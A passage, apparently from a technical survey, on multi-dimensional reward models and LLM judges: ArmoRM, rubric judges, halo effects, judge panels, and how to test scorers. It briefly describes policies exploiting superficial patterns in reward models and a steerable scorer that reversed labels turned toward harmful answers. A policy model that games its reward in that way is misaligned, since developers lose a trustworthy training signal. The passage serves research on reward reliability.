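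On RewardBench, which measures how often a scorer picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM got 89.0%. The single-output model it was built on got 83.6%, and a model with 340 billion parameters got 89.3%. The largest gains over the single-output model were on hard conversations and reasoning, while accuracy on easy conversations fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The comparison doesn't show how much the separate scores contributed, because the gate was also trained on a million pairs, and a single output refitted on the same pairs might have improved too.

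### Why the outputs do not share a scale

HelpSteer's ratings ran from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, and BeaverTails' labels were only true or false. ArmoRM maps all of them to the range from 0 to 1, but the same score means different things on different outputs. A score of 0.75 means a 3 out of 4 from people on HelpSteer's helpfulness, a 7.75 out of 10 from GPT-4 on UltraFeedback's overall score, and roughly a 75% chance that an annotator would call the answer safe on the safety output.

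Typical values also differ between outputs. The average coherence rating in HelpSteer2 is 0.91 after mapping, so 0.85 would be below average for coherence but might be excellent for another output. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback as separate outputs because different raters had followed different instructions.

Another problem with Bradley-Terry scores is that their spread depends on how consistently annotators chose. If 70% of annotators prefer the better of two answers, the fitted scores differ by 0.85 points, and if 90% do, they differ by 2.2. In a plain sum, the dimension with more consistent labels would have about two and a half times the influence, even though nobody chose to give it more weight.

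*ReWorld* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the example of one output that ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 1 to 5. It adds a second Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted sum of the outputs to push them into comparable ranges during training. However, this loss only requires the sum to rank pairs correctly, so one output can still dominate if it predicts overall preference well enough alone. Developers can also rescale the scores before summing them.

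Another way out is to have the same raters score every answer on every dimension. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, did this with two language models, which rated 20,000 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. The targets are the averages of the two ratings. As in ArmoRM, the scores come from linear functions of a frozen network's features $z$, this time squeezed into the range of the ratings:

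$$s_k=1+4\,\sigma(w_k^\top z+b_k)$$

ProbeRM has no gate and ranks answers by the plain average of the five scores.

### Whether several outputs judge better than one

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared scorers with about 8 billion parameters on four sets of answers. In the last set, teachers chose the answers they preferred from educational software. All figures are percentages.

| Scorer | Outputs | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' preferences |
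|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 | 65.4 | 53.4 | 67.6 | 53.6 |
| Skywork-Reward | 1 | 71.5 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 56.5 |
| ProbeRM | 5 | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 64.4 |

Skywork-Reward beats ArmoRM everywhere with a single output, so extra outputs don't make a scorer accurate. In ProbeRM's ablation, the 8-billion-parameter network averaged 62.5% as an ordinary reward model without the new ratings. Training one output on the average of the five ratings raised this to 67.0%, and using five outputs raised it to 68.1%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from the better labels. For the 4-billion-parameter version, five outputs added only 0.2 points over one. The main reason to have several outputs is that a developer can inspect and reweight them.

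Inspecting the separate scores helps only if each one tracks the quality it is meant to measure. To test this, the researchers had a language model damage each of 200 good answers in five ways, one per dimension, and people corrected the edits. Each kind of damage lowered the targeted score the most. But damage to clarity lowered the compliance score almost as much as the clarity score (by 0.858 and 0.929 on a scale from 1 to 5), and those two drops alone lowered the overall average by 0.36. Damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.153, and since no other score fell more, the average fell by at most that much. The clarity edits may have been more severe. If they weren't, a policy trained on the average could gain more from making its answers clearer than from making them more accurate.

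In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined how ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward compute their scores. After each layer, Nadaf measured the gap between the preferred and rejected answers along the direction that determines the final score. Skywork-Reward reached half of the final gap only after 90% to 93% of its layers, whatever the kind of pair. ArmoRM reached half after 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

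Nadaf then listed the ten components that contributed most to the score for each of four kinds of pair (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). On a scale where 1 means identical lists, Skywork-Reward's lists overlapped by 0.88 on average, and ArmoRM's by 0.50 to 0.58. Nadaf concludes that Skywork-Reward, which has a single output, uses the same components for every dimension, while ArmoRM, which has several, has components specific to each.

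ArmoRM's construction makes that explanation doubtful. Its 19 outputs were added to a network that had already been trained to give a single score and was then frozen, so fitting them can't have changed the network. The differences must come from how the two networks were first trained, or from the direction Nadaf measured along, which for ArmoRM was the average of its 19 outputs. Comparing ArmoRM with its own original single output would answer the question. The lists of components are also weak evidence about causes. When Nadaf swapped a component's activity between two answers and measured the change in score, the components with large effects were not the ones with large contributions. The rank correlation between effect and contribution was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM, although Nadaf used only one pair of answers per quality.

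### Steering a scorer with examples

Adding a dimension to ArmoRM requires new ratings and another regression. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a scorer that instead scores a new answer by a standard it infers from up to 64 comparisons at the start of its input. Each comparison contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A developer can change the standard by changing these comparisons.

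For each answer the network returns a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. For two answers, these give

$$\mu=\sigma(u_1-u_2),\qquad \tau=\log(1+e^{s_1})+\log(1+e^{s_2})+1$$

The first quantity is the usual Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer answer 1. The second measures how much evidence supports it: the network's belief about the probability is a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$, which gets narrower as $\tau$ grows. The loss rewards belief in the observed choice and penalizes distance from a flat distribution, with a weight $\lambda/N$ that shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. Hong and colleagues prove that the best value of $\mu$ for a training pair is

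$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the ceiling is 91.7% after one example and 99.4% after 16. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such ceiling and keeps pushing towards 100%.

To test trade-offs, the researchers mixed examples from two parts of RM-Bench, one with harmless prompts that a model should answer and one with dangerous prompts that it should refuse. As they raised the share of "answer" examples from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose smoothly on the harmless prompts and fell on the dangerous ones. They summarize this trade-off by its *hypervolume*, the area under the Pareto front, which is 1 for a scorer that can be fully accurate on both. With 32 examples, the best version reached 0.99. Almost no trade-off remained, because the two sets of prompts differ and a scorer that takes the prompt as input can satisfy both standards. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the same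 pair of answers has both a helpfulness label and a safety label, the best hypervolume was only 0.40.

This flexibility has drawbacks. On RM-Bench as a whole, accuracy was 60.5% with one example and took 64 examples to reach 70.8%, about the same as an ordinary reward model (70.2%). The scorer returns one score at a time, so a reward vector takes one run per dimension, each with its own examples. It also follows bad examples, so anyone who can edit them can reverse its preferences. When the researchers reversed the labels, it preferred the more harmful or dishonest answer up to 89% of the time.

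The scorer also worked as a GRPO reward for mathematics. The policy trained with it solved 53.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 50.4% for a policy trained by checking final answers. The difference is 17 problems, and another setting of $\lambda$ gave 50.2%, so the improvement may not be real.

### Judges that apply a rubric

A rubric states the standard in words. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has a judge score every criterion $k$ from 0 to 4, rescales the result to a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, and takes the weighted mean:

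$$R_{\text{rubric}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each task, and the reward is the unweighted fraction that the answer meets. An answer to the wasp question that omits only the allergy warning would therefore score the same as one that omits only the advice to wait until dusk.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) addresses this problem with a method from educational testing. It treats each verdict as evidence about the answer's quality $q$, where an answer of that quality meets criterion $k$ with probability $\sigma(a_k(q-b_k))$. A network reads the prompt and the criterion's text and predicts the criterion's difficulty $b_k$ and its discrimination $a_k$, which is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The trained policy beat one trained with ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points on criteria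 met. When the judge checked only the most informative half of the criteria, the result stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. But the method assumes that all criteria reflect one underlying quality, so for a rubric that mixes helpfulness with safety, it would hide the conflict between them that a reward vector should reveal.

Checking fewer criteria is attractive because judging is expensive. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected verdicts on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, cost 6.3 cents for all the pairs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 20 dollars, 325 times as much. A training step with 128 prompts, 8 rollouts per prompt and 20 criteria per rollout needs 20,480 verdicts, which at those prices would cost about 84 dollars with Gemini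 and 26 cents with Jev. Jev was not much less accurate than the language-model judges. In 27 comparisons with them, it was significantly less accurate in four and significantly more accurate in four.

Reading a judge's internal features, as ArmoRM does, also saves time. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge of this kind, and the policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long.

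The choice of judge also affects the trained policy. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model using the same rubrics but five different judges, and got substantially different results. A simple average of the judges did no better than the best one.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write the rubrics, and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. This checks the total score against human preference but doesn't test the individual criteria, so a rubric can rank the reports correctly even if its criteria don't match people's reasons for preferring one.

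### Program checks and the scorers used in production

Programs can check some qualities exactly, such as whether a sum is right or a file has the required format. *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model for text and images, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and $\sigma(\text{score})$ otherwise, where $\text{score}$ is the learned score. This combined reward beat the program check alone on all nine reported figures, by 0.6 to 7.6 points. But a wrong answer with a learned score of 3 still gets 0.95, nearly as much as a right one.

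*DEEPRUBRIC* adds its signals together instead, with weights of 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 each for format and citations, and 0.1 for use of the search tool. A report that failed every criterion in its rubric could still receive half the maximum reward. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training agents, sends each rollout to a program check, a rubric judge or both, depending on the task. If the program crashes, a judge takes over. *AgentOmnia* then converts every result to 0 or 1, which puts program checks and rubric scores on one scale but no longer distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

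*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a similar mixture of program checks, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. *GLM-5* (2026) gives the reasons for combining them. Trained reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but a policy can exploit superficial patterns that these models score highly. Judges that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one run to the next. Rules are precise but cover only what a developer can state as a rule.

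DeepSeek has gone further, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses programs and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and has dropped trained single-score reward models for everything else. Instead, the policy itself grades those rollouts using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. According to the report, this gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. The risk is that the judge shares the policy's mistakes. For example, a policy that has learned the false claim that wasps reuse old nests may give full marks to an answer that repeats it, unless the rubric lists the claim as an error. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* uses a judge from outside the policy, partly to limit this risk.

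## Checking that each score measures its own dimension

Several scores can carry little more information than one, as HelpSteer2's ratings of helpfulness and correctness did. One possible cause is the *halo effect*, in which a response's quality on one dimension changes the score it gets for another.

To see the damage, suppose a judge moves every score towards the response's own average:

$$s_k=(1-h)\,t_k+h\,\bar t$$

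Here $t_k$ is the score the response deserves on dimension $k$, $\bar t$ is the average of its deserved scores, and $h$ is the strength of the halo. The table applies the formula to the four invented answers about the wasp nest and lists scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, in that order.

| Rollout | No halo | $h=0.5$ | $h=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed, no precautions | 9, 4, 8 | 8, 5.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 6.25, 7.25 |
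| B: advises pest control | 3, 10, 8 | 5, 8.5, 7.5 | 6, 7.75, 7.25 |
| C: shorter, with precautions | 7, 8, 8 | 7.33, 7.83, 7.83 | 7.5, 7.75, 7.75 |
| D: contains a false claim | 7, 7, 3 | 6.33, 6.33, 4.33 | 6, 6, 5 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with harmlessness | −0.93 | −0.69 | +0.08 |

The halo leaves every total unchanged, so a developer who tracked only the plain sum wouldn't notice it. But as the halo strengthens, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness fades from the scores and then disappears. With the strongest halo, C dominates the other three responses and is the only one left on the Pareto front, although the responses haven't changed. A developer would conclude that the two goals don't conflict on this prompt.

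Early evidence suggested that language models confuse dimensions more than people do. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that a model's scores on different aspects of a text correlated much more strongly with one another than human scores did. A model's scores for one aspect sometimes matched human scores for a clearly different aspect better than they matched human scores for the same aspect.

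### CorrGap: comparing texts that people scored alike

A judge with a halo should do worst on texts that are good in one way and bad in another. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, built a measure called CorrGap on this idea. It needs texts that people have scored on every dimension. For a target dimension such as relevance, it works as follows:

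1. Convert each human score to a percentile among all the texts, because people use the scale differently on different dimensions.
2. For each text, take the distance between its percentile on relevance and its average percentile on the other dimensions.
3. Among texts with the same human score for relevance, put the half with the largest distances in an "uneven" group and the rest in an "even" group. Do this for every relevance score.
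4. In each group, correlate the judge's relevance scores with the human ones. CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations.

The third step matters because a correlation depends on how much the scores vary. If most of the uneven texts had a 4 for relevance while the even ones ranged from 1 to 5, the correlation would be lower in the uneven group even for a judge with no halo effect.

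To check the measure, Li and Chaturvedi applied it to FactScore, a method that should have almost no halo. FactScore splits a summary into small factual claims and counts how many the source document supports, so clumsy prose can hardly affect the result. With three language models doing the checking, its CorrGap was between 0.050 and 0.059, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. When the same models reasoned about factual consistency in the ordinary way before giving a score, CorrGap was between 0.120 and 0.224, and every gap was significant. Without the third step, FactScore would have failed the test with two of the three models.

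The FactScore control also rules out errors in the human scores as the main cause of the gap for factual consistency. A text whose relevance score is out of line with its other scores is more likely to have a mistaken relevance score, and such errors would lower the correlation in the uneven group for any judge. FactScore's gap stayed small even though it was tested against the same human scores in the same groups. The other dimensions have no such control.

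Li and Chaturvedi tested ten language models as judges of news summaries, chat replies, stories and review summaries, using 18 dimensions in total. The table shows six of the models, each writing out its reasoning before scoring. Accuracy is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a judge ranks texts exactly as people do and about 0 when it ranks them at random.

| Judge | Accuracy | Average CorrGap | News | Chat | Stories | Reviews | Significant dimensions |
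|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.433 | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.195 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.415 | 0.183 | 0.300 | 0.131 | 0.113 | 0.189 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.407 | 0.164 | 0.253 | 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.185 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.404 | 0.161 | 0.263 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.161 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.271 | 0.166 | 0.239 | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.245 | 10 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 0.263 | 0.142 | 0.204 | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.113 | 10 |

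Wherever the gap was significant, the judge did worse on the uneven texts, as expected from a halo effect. Larger models were more accurate but no less prone to the effect, and Llama 3.3 70B had a bigger gap than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the ten judges was a frontier model, so the strongest current judges may behave differently.

A low CorrGap isn't enough to recommend a judge. A judge that scored at random would have a gap near zero, since it would be equally useless in both groups. M-Prometheus has both the lowest gap in the table and the lowest accuracy. Chance also inflates CorrGap, because an absolute difference can't be negative. The review dataset has only 140 texts, and many of its large gaps are not statistically significant.

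The significance test may be lenient. Li and Chaturvedi tried it on artificial scores with purely random errors, where p-values should average 50%, but the average was about 24% on all four datasets. That is what one would expect from a one-sided test whose direction is chosen to match the observed difference. Such a test gives false positives 10% of the time instead of 5%. It would add about two spurious dimensions out of 18, too few to change the conclusion.

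DimCheck addresses this by editing the judge's reasoning. After the judge writes its usual analysis, a language model goes through the other dimensions one by one and deletes any evidence that concerns them and not the target dimension. The judge then gives a new score based on what is left. In one case, a judge was scoring a story's relevance to its prompt, and its analysis included criticism that the story lacked a clear structure and jumped between events. Deleting that criticism raised the score from 2 to 3, which matched the human score.

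DimCheck lowered the average CorrGap by about an eighth, with accuracy almost unchanged. The gap fell from 0.183 to 0.164 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.161 to 0.142 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.164 to 0.139 for Qwen3 32B. DimCheck edited between 56% and 84% of the analyses but changed only 8% to 10% of the scores, so either most of the evidence about other dimensions had little effect on the score, or the judge formed the same impression again from the text. Simply telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions changed the average gap by 0.003 or less. Editing is also slow. Scoring the news summaries with Llama took 20 minutes, and editing the analyses took another 120. A small model trained to do the editing cut that to about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

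### Why correlated scores do not prove a halo

Pupils who argue well usually also write grammatically, so even a careful examiner would give correlated marks for argument and grammar. A high correlation between two scores may therefore come from the responses, the scorer or both.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two in an audit of essay marking, with hypotheses and decision rules fixed before data collection. Twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays on the five competencies of Brazil's school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, and the human marks correlated at 0.64, in the middle of that range.

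The audit therefore used *residual halo*. A statistical model predicts each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Suppose it predicts 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. One such case means little, but if a judge's marks on two competencies regularly deviate from the predictions together, something other than the essay's overall quality links them.

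The judges averaged 0.264 on this measure. The human comparison used trained raters' trait marks on two of the English essay sets, which gave values near zero on one set and 0.26 on the other. Compared with the pooled human figure of 0.148, the judges exceeded the preregistered threshold for excess halo by 0.016.

The result reversed when Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same traits on the same English essays as the human raters and fitted one model to everybody. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because this check came after the original result was known.

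The human raters' residual halo figures rose sharply between the two analyses, though their marks hadn't changed. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from all the raters it includes, so any impression that most of them share counts as quality. With eleven judges and two people in the model, the estimate depends mostly on the judges, and the model couldn't detect a halo that all the judges shared. The second comparison may therefore understate the judges' halo, and residual halo figures from different studies can't be compared.

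When six of the cheaper judges marked each competency in a separate call instead of all five together, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a decrease for five of the six. The essays, competencies and judges stayed the same, so the difference comes from using separate calls.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric

Scoring all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but the judge's verdict on one criterion can influence its verdict on the next. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this influence on HealthBench's medical conversations, with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict on a criterion 88.7% of the time whether it saw that criterion alone or with the others. Only 36% of conversations had no changed verdicts. If each verdict changed independently 11.3% of the time, 30% of conversations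 with ten criteria would have no changes. The observed 36% is close to that, so the changes are probably spread across most conversations rather than concentrated in a few.

On questions about scientific research, where scores ran from 0 to 4, the average change in a score grew from 0.20 with two criteria in the call to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed the judges' verdicts. Reruns agreed at least 98% of the time, which suggests random variation isn't the cause. However, the judges always chose the most probable next token, which leaves reruns little room to differ.

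A verdict can match the isolated one and still be wrong. On HealthBench, the two larger judges agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged each criterion alone, but the two smaller ones agreed with it 2.4 and 4.4 percentage points more often when they judged criteria together. Related criteria may sometimes give a weak judge useful context.

Rao and Callison-Burch (September 2026) provide the broadest comparison, running three judges both ways on nine sets of answers with human labels. Only four of the 27 resulting changes in accuracy were statistically significant. Reading the whole rubric raised two judges' accuracy on learners' essays by about 6 points, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's on long answers to everyday questions by 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's on HelpSteer2 by 4.5.

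| Judge | Cost of separate calls, relative to one call | Verdicts that differ between the two methods | Verdicts that differ when the same whole-rubric call is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.82 times | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.79 times | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.23 times | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much, mainly because a judge has to reason about and explain each criterion either way. DeepSeek's cost ratio is lower partly because of how an intermediary routed and billed the requests; at list prices it would be 1.56. The last column gives the background noise, which accounts for about half of the changes between methods. The rest suggest a real effect of the method, though the two sets of runs were eight days apart and the models may have changed in between.

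Two judges can be equally accurate even if only one shows a halo effect, because accuracy doesn't depend on which answers the errors fall on. If a judge wrongly lowers harmlessness scores on unhelpful answers and wrongly raises them on helpful ones, the reward vector loses the conflict between the two dimensions that a developer wanted to see. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images, looked for this directly and found that judging all criteria together generally made judges less sensitive to trade-offs between them, even though the joint prompt explicitly told them to keep the criteria apart. The effect differed by model, as it did in Li and Chaturvedi's test, where joint scoring raised CorrGap from 0.164 to 0.205 for Qwen3 32B but lowered it from 0.161 to 0.152 for Gemma 3 27B.

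Scoring all criteria in one call harms the scores more clearly than it harms the policies trained on them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with GRPO on rewards from two judges. When the judges scored all criteria in one call, accuracy and repeatability each fell in seven of eight settings. More rollouts of the same prompt also received identical rewards, which gives GRPO less to learn from. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list. The policies trained on these rewards still came out ahead in 6 of 16 comparisons, a split that could easily be chance.

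Separate calls are therefore worthwhile when the purpose is to measure a trade-off, but one call is often enough if the developer only needs a total score.

### Nine judges, two votes

Another common safeguard is to average several judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this adds, using nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli correlated their errors across 1,000 items, and then applied a formula from survey statistics:

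$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average of 0.391, this gives $9/4.13=2.18$ independent votes. More judges of the same sort would never bring the number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the nine judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

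These figures concern independence between judges, which is separate from independence between dimensions. Nine judges could make identical errors about honesty while each kept honesty distinct from helpfulness, or make unrelated errors while each had a strong halo of its own. Putting correlations between dimension scores into the same formula would not give the number of real dimensions, because qualities can go together in the responses themselves. The panel result does imply that averaging judges won't remove a halo they share. When scoring rubrics, language models also repeated 96% of the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that works quite differently. Rao and Callison-Burch would have expected 50% if the errors were independent.

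Judges can also agree on most attributes of two responses but disagree about which response is better. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared pairs of responses, both overall and separately on 87 attributes such as clarity and specificity. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes, counting only verdicts that held in both orders of presentation, so part of their disagreement came from how they weighted the attributes. Keeping the attribute verdicts but fitting new weights to reference labels raised average accuracy on unseen pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. However, judges who chose different winners agreed much less about factual accuracy (64.2%) than about harmfulness (91.5%), and new weights cannot correct a wrong verdict on factual accuracy.

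### Testing a scorer before using it

The check should start with human-labelled responses that are good on one dimension and bad on another, such as thorough but dangerous answers, polite but false ones, and safe but unhelpful refusals. Random samples contain few of these, and a judge that lets its view of one dimension influence its scores on others can look accurate on the rest. Different people should label each dimension, since one person rating them all brings the same bias into the human labels. It also helps to choose the uneven responses with one set of labels and test the judge against another, so that the same labelling mistakes don't affect both the selection and the result. CorrGap then gives a figure for each dimension. With about a hundred responses, only a large gap will be distinguishable from chance.

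Next, a developer can edit responses so that one quality changes and the others stay the same. In the wasp-nest example, the developer could add the false claim about old nests to one copy of answer C and delete the precautions from another. The first edit should lower truthfulness and the second harmlessness. A change in any other score is leakage, unless it follows from the definitions. HelpSteer2's helpfulness, for example, includes getting the facts right, so a false claim should lower it too. The developer should write down the expected changes before running the test. People need to check the edits, as they did for the 18 kinds of edit in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* and for the damaged answers that exposed the overlap between clarity and compliance in ProbeRM. For some dimensions, such as the relevance of a summary, a clean edit is hard to make, and the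 developer has to rely on the labelled responses alone.

The developer should then score the same responses several times. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two scorings of the same responses, the average of $m$ scorings has a reliability of

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

so a judge with a reliability of 0.67 reaches 0.80 with two scorings and 0.89 with four. The responses should be rollouts of the same prompt, since those are what GRPO compares, and a judge can rank easy prompts above hard ones very reliably while barely distinguishing two answers to either. Low reliability also distorts any conflict measured later.

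If one call returns all the scores, repeated calls can also reveal a halo. The test compares two correlations: helpfulness with harmlessness from the same call, and helpfulness with harmlessness from a different call. If the same-call correlation is higher, the excess comes from a halo specific to that call. The test cannot detect a halo that recurs in every call.

Scoring a response repeatedly can make its score more reliable without making it more accurate. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two scorings were enough for a reliability of 0.80, but on three of four English essay sets even the best judge was further from a trained rater's marks than a second trained rater was. The judges also differed in average severity by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant shift in severity cancels out under GRPO, but it matters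 when a developer sets a pass mark. In 56% of the whole sample, one severe judge failed an essay that had passed by the human marks. Calibrating that judge on 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

A new version of a judge needs the same tests. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the audit. The wording of the scale also needs checking. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to each level of a rubric, kept the descriptions, and converted the results back. Scores changed more than they did between two identical runs, so the judges were responding partly to the numbers.

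The last check is for length bias. A developer can pad a response with restatements and see which scores rise. A longer answer is sometimes better, which a uniform correction like ArmoRM's ignores, so it also helps to compare how strongly length predicts the judge's scores and human scores among answers to the same prompt. The result depends heavily on the task. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no length bias when judges marked exam answers against a rubric, and differences between judges accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores. In the essay audit, which also used a rubric, they accounted for 16.7%. The exam rubrics contained the official answers, which provided nearly all of the benefit. An open-ended request has no official answer to put in the rubric, so even if a judge shows no length bias on exam questions, the developer should repeat the check on the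 prompts that the policy will train on.

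## Measuring conflict by sampling many responses

A scorer that rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately can show whether a policy's responses achieve both at once, but only if it scores several responses to each prompt. A risky answer about insecticide and a safe answer about poetry may differ in risk only because the questions differ. When the responses all answer the same prompt, differences between their scores come from the responses or from scoring errors.

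### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and keep them fixed, since a different set of prompts may show a different amount of conflict.
2. Sample $N$ independent rollouts of each prompt, with the temperature and length limit that training will use.
3. Score every rollout on every dimension, and keep the bad ones.
4. Compute the statistics for each prompt before combining prompts.

The third step produces a table for each prompt, with a row for each rollout and a column for each dimension. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a table to train role-playing characters, with columns for basic conversation, knowledge of the character and style. It reports that long, structured answers tend to score well on knowledge but often lose the character's voice.

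Four statistics summarize the table. The *within-prompt correlation* measures whether rollouts that are better than usual for their prompt on one dimension are also better than usual on the other. For helpfulness scores $h$ and harmlessness scores $s$, with $x$ numbering the prompts and $i$ the rollouts, it is

$$r_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_{x,i}(h_{xi}-\bar h_x)(s_{xi}-\bar s_x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,i}(h_{xi}-\bar h_x)^2\;\sum_{x,i}(s_{xi}-\bar s_x)^2}}$$

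where $\bar h_x$ and $\bar s_x$ are the averages for prompt $x$. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of rollouts, always from the same prompt, in which both dimensions favour the same rollout. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) calls a pair conflicting when two dimensions favour different responses, and finds that such pairs can be useful for training, so a developer shouldn't discard them automatically. The other two statistics are the size of the Pareto front among the sampled rollouts and the *joint pass rate* $p$, the probability that one rollout meets the thresholds on all dimensions.

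The table applies all four to helpfulness and harmlessness in the wasp-nest example, where the four rollouts scored (9, 4), (3, 10), (7, 8) and (7, 7). The pass mark is 7 on both dimensions.

| Statistic | Wasp-nest rollouts | Expected if the two scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | −0.93 | 0 |
| Pairwise agreement, leaving out one tie | 0 of 5 pairs | Half the pairs |
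| Rollouts on the front | 3 of 4 | 2.1 of 4 |
| Joint pass rate | 50% | 56% |

The correlation is strongly negative, yet half the rollouts pass on both dimensions. Three rollouts that scored (9, 7), (8, 8) and (7, 9) would have a correlation of −1 and a joint pass rate of 100%, while three that scored (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would have a correlation of +1 and a joint pass rate of 0%. Correlation measures only how the scores move together, so a developer needs the pass rate to see whether the policy produces acceptable responses.

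The joint pass rate can be low even when the dimensions don't conflict. If 10% of rollouts pass on each of two unrelated dimensions, only 1% will pass on both. The developer should therefore compare $p$ with the product of the separate pass rates. The 56% in the table is this product ($0.75\times0.75$).

The size of the front also needs a baseline. With two unrelated dimensions and no ties, the front of $N$ rollouts contains $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$ rollouts on average, which is 3.4 for 16 rollouts and 4.7 for 64. With three unrelated dimensions, the averages are 6.5 and 12.1, so 64 rollouts can show a dozen apparent trade-offs without any conflict between the dimensions.

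### Conflict with the group average

Some training methods compare each rollout with its group instead. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as conflicted when its advantage is positive on one dimension and negative on another. In the wasp-nest example, the averages are 6.5 for helpfulness and 7.25 for harmlessness. Rollout C, the shorter instructions with precautions, is above both averages, so it is not conflicted, but the other three are. Adding a fifth rollout that scores 10 and 5 would change the averages to 7.2 and 6.8. C would then be below average on helpfulness and count as conflicted, although its own scores haven't changed.

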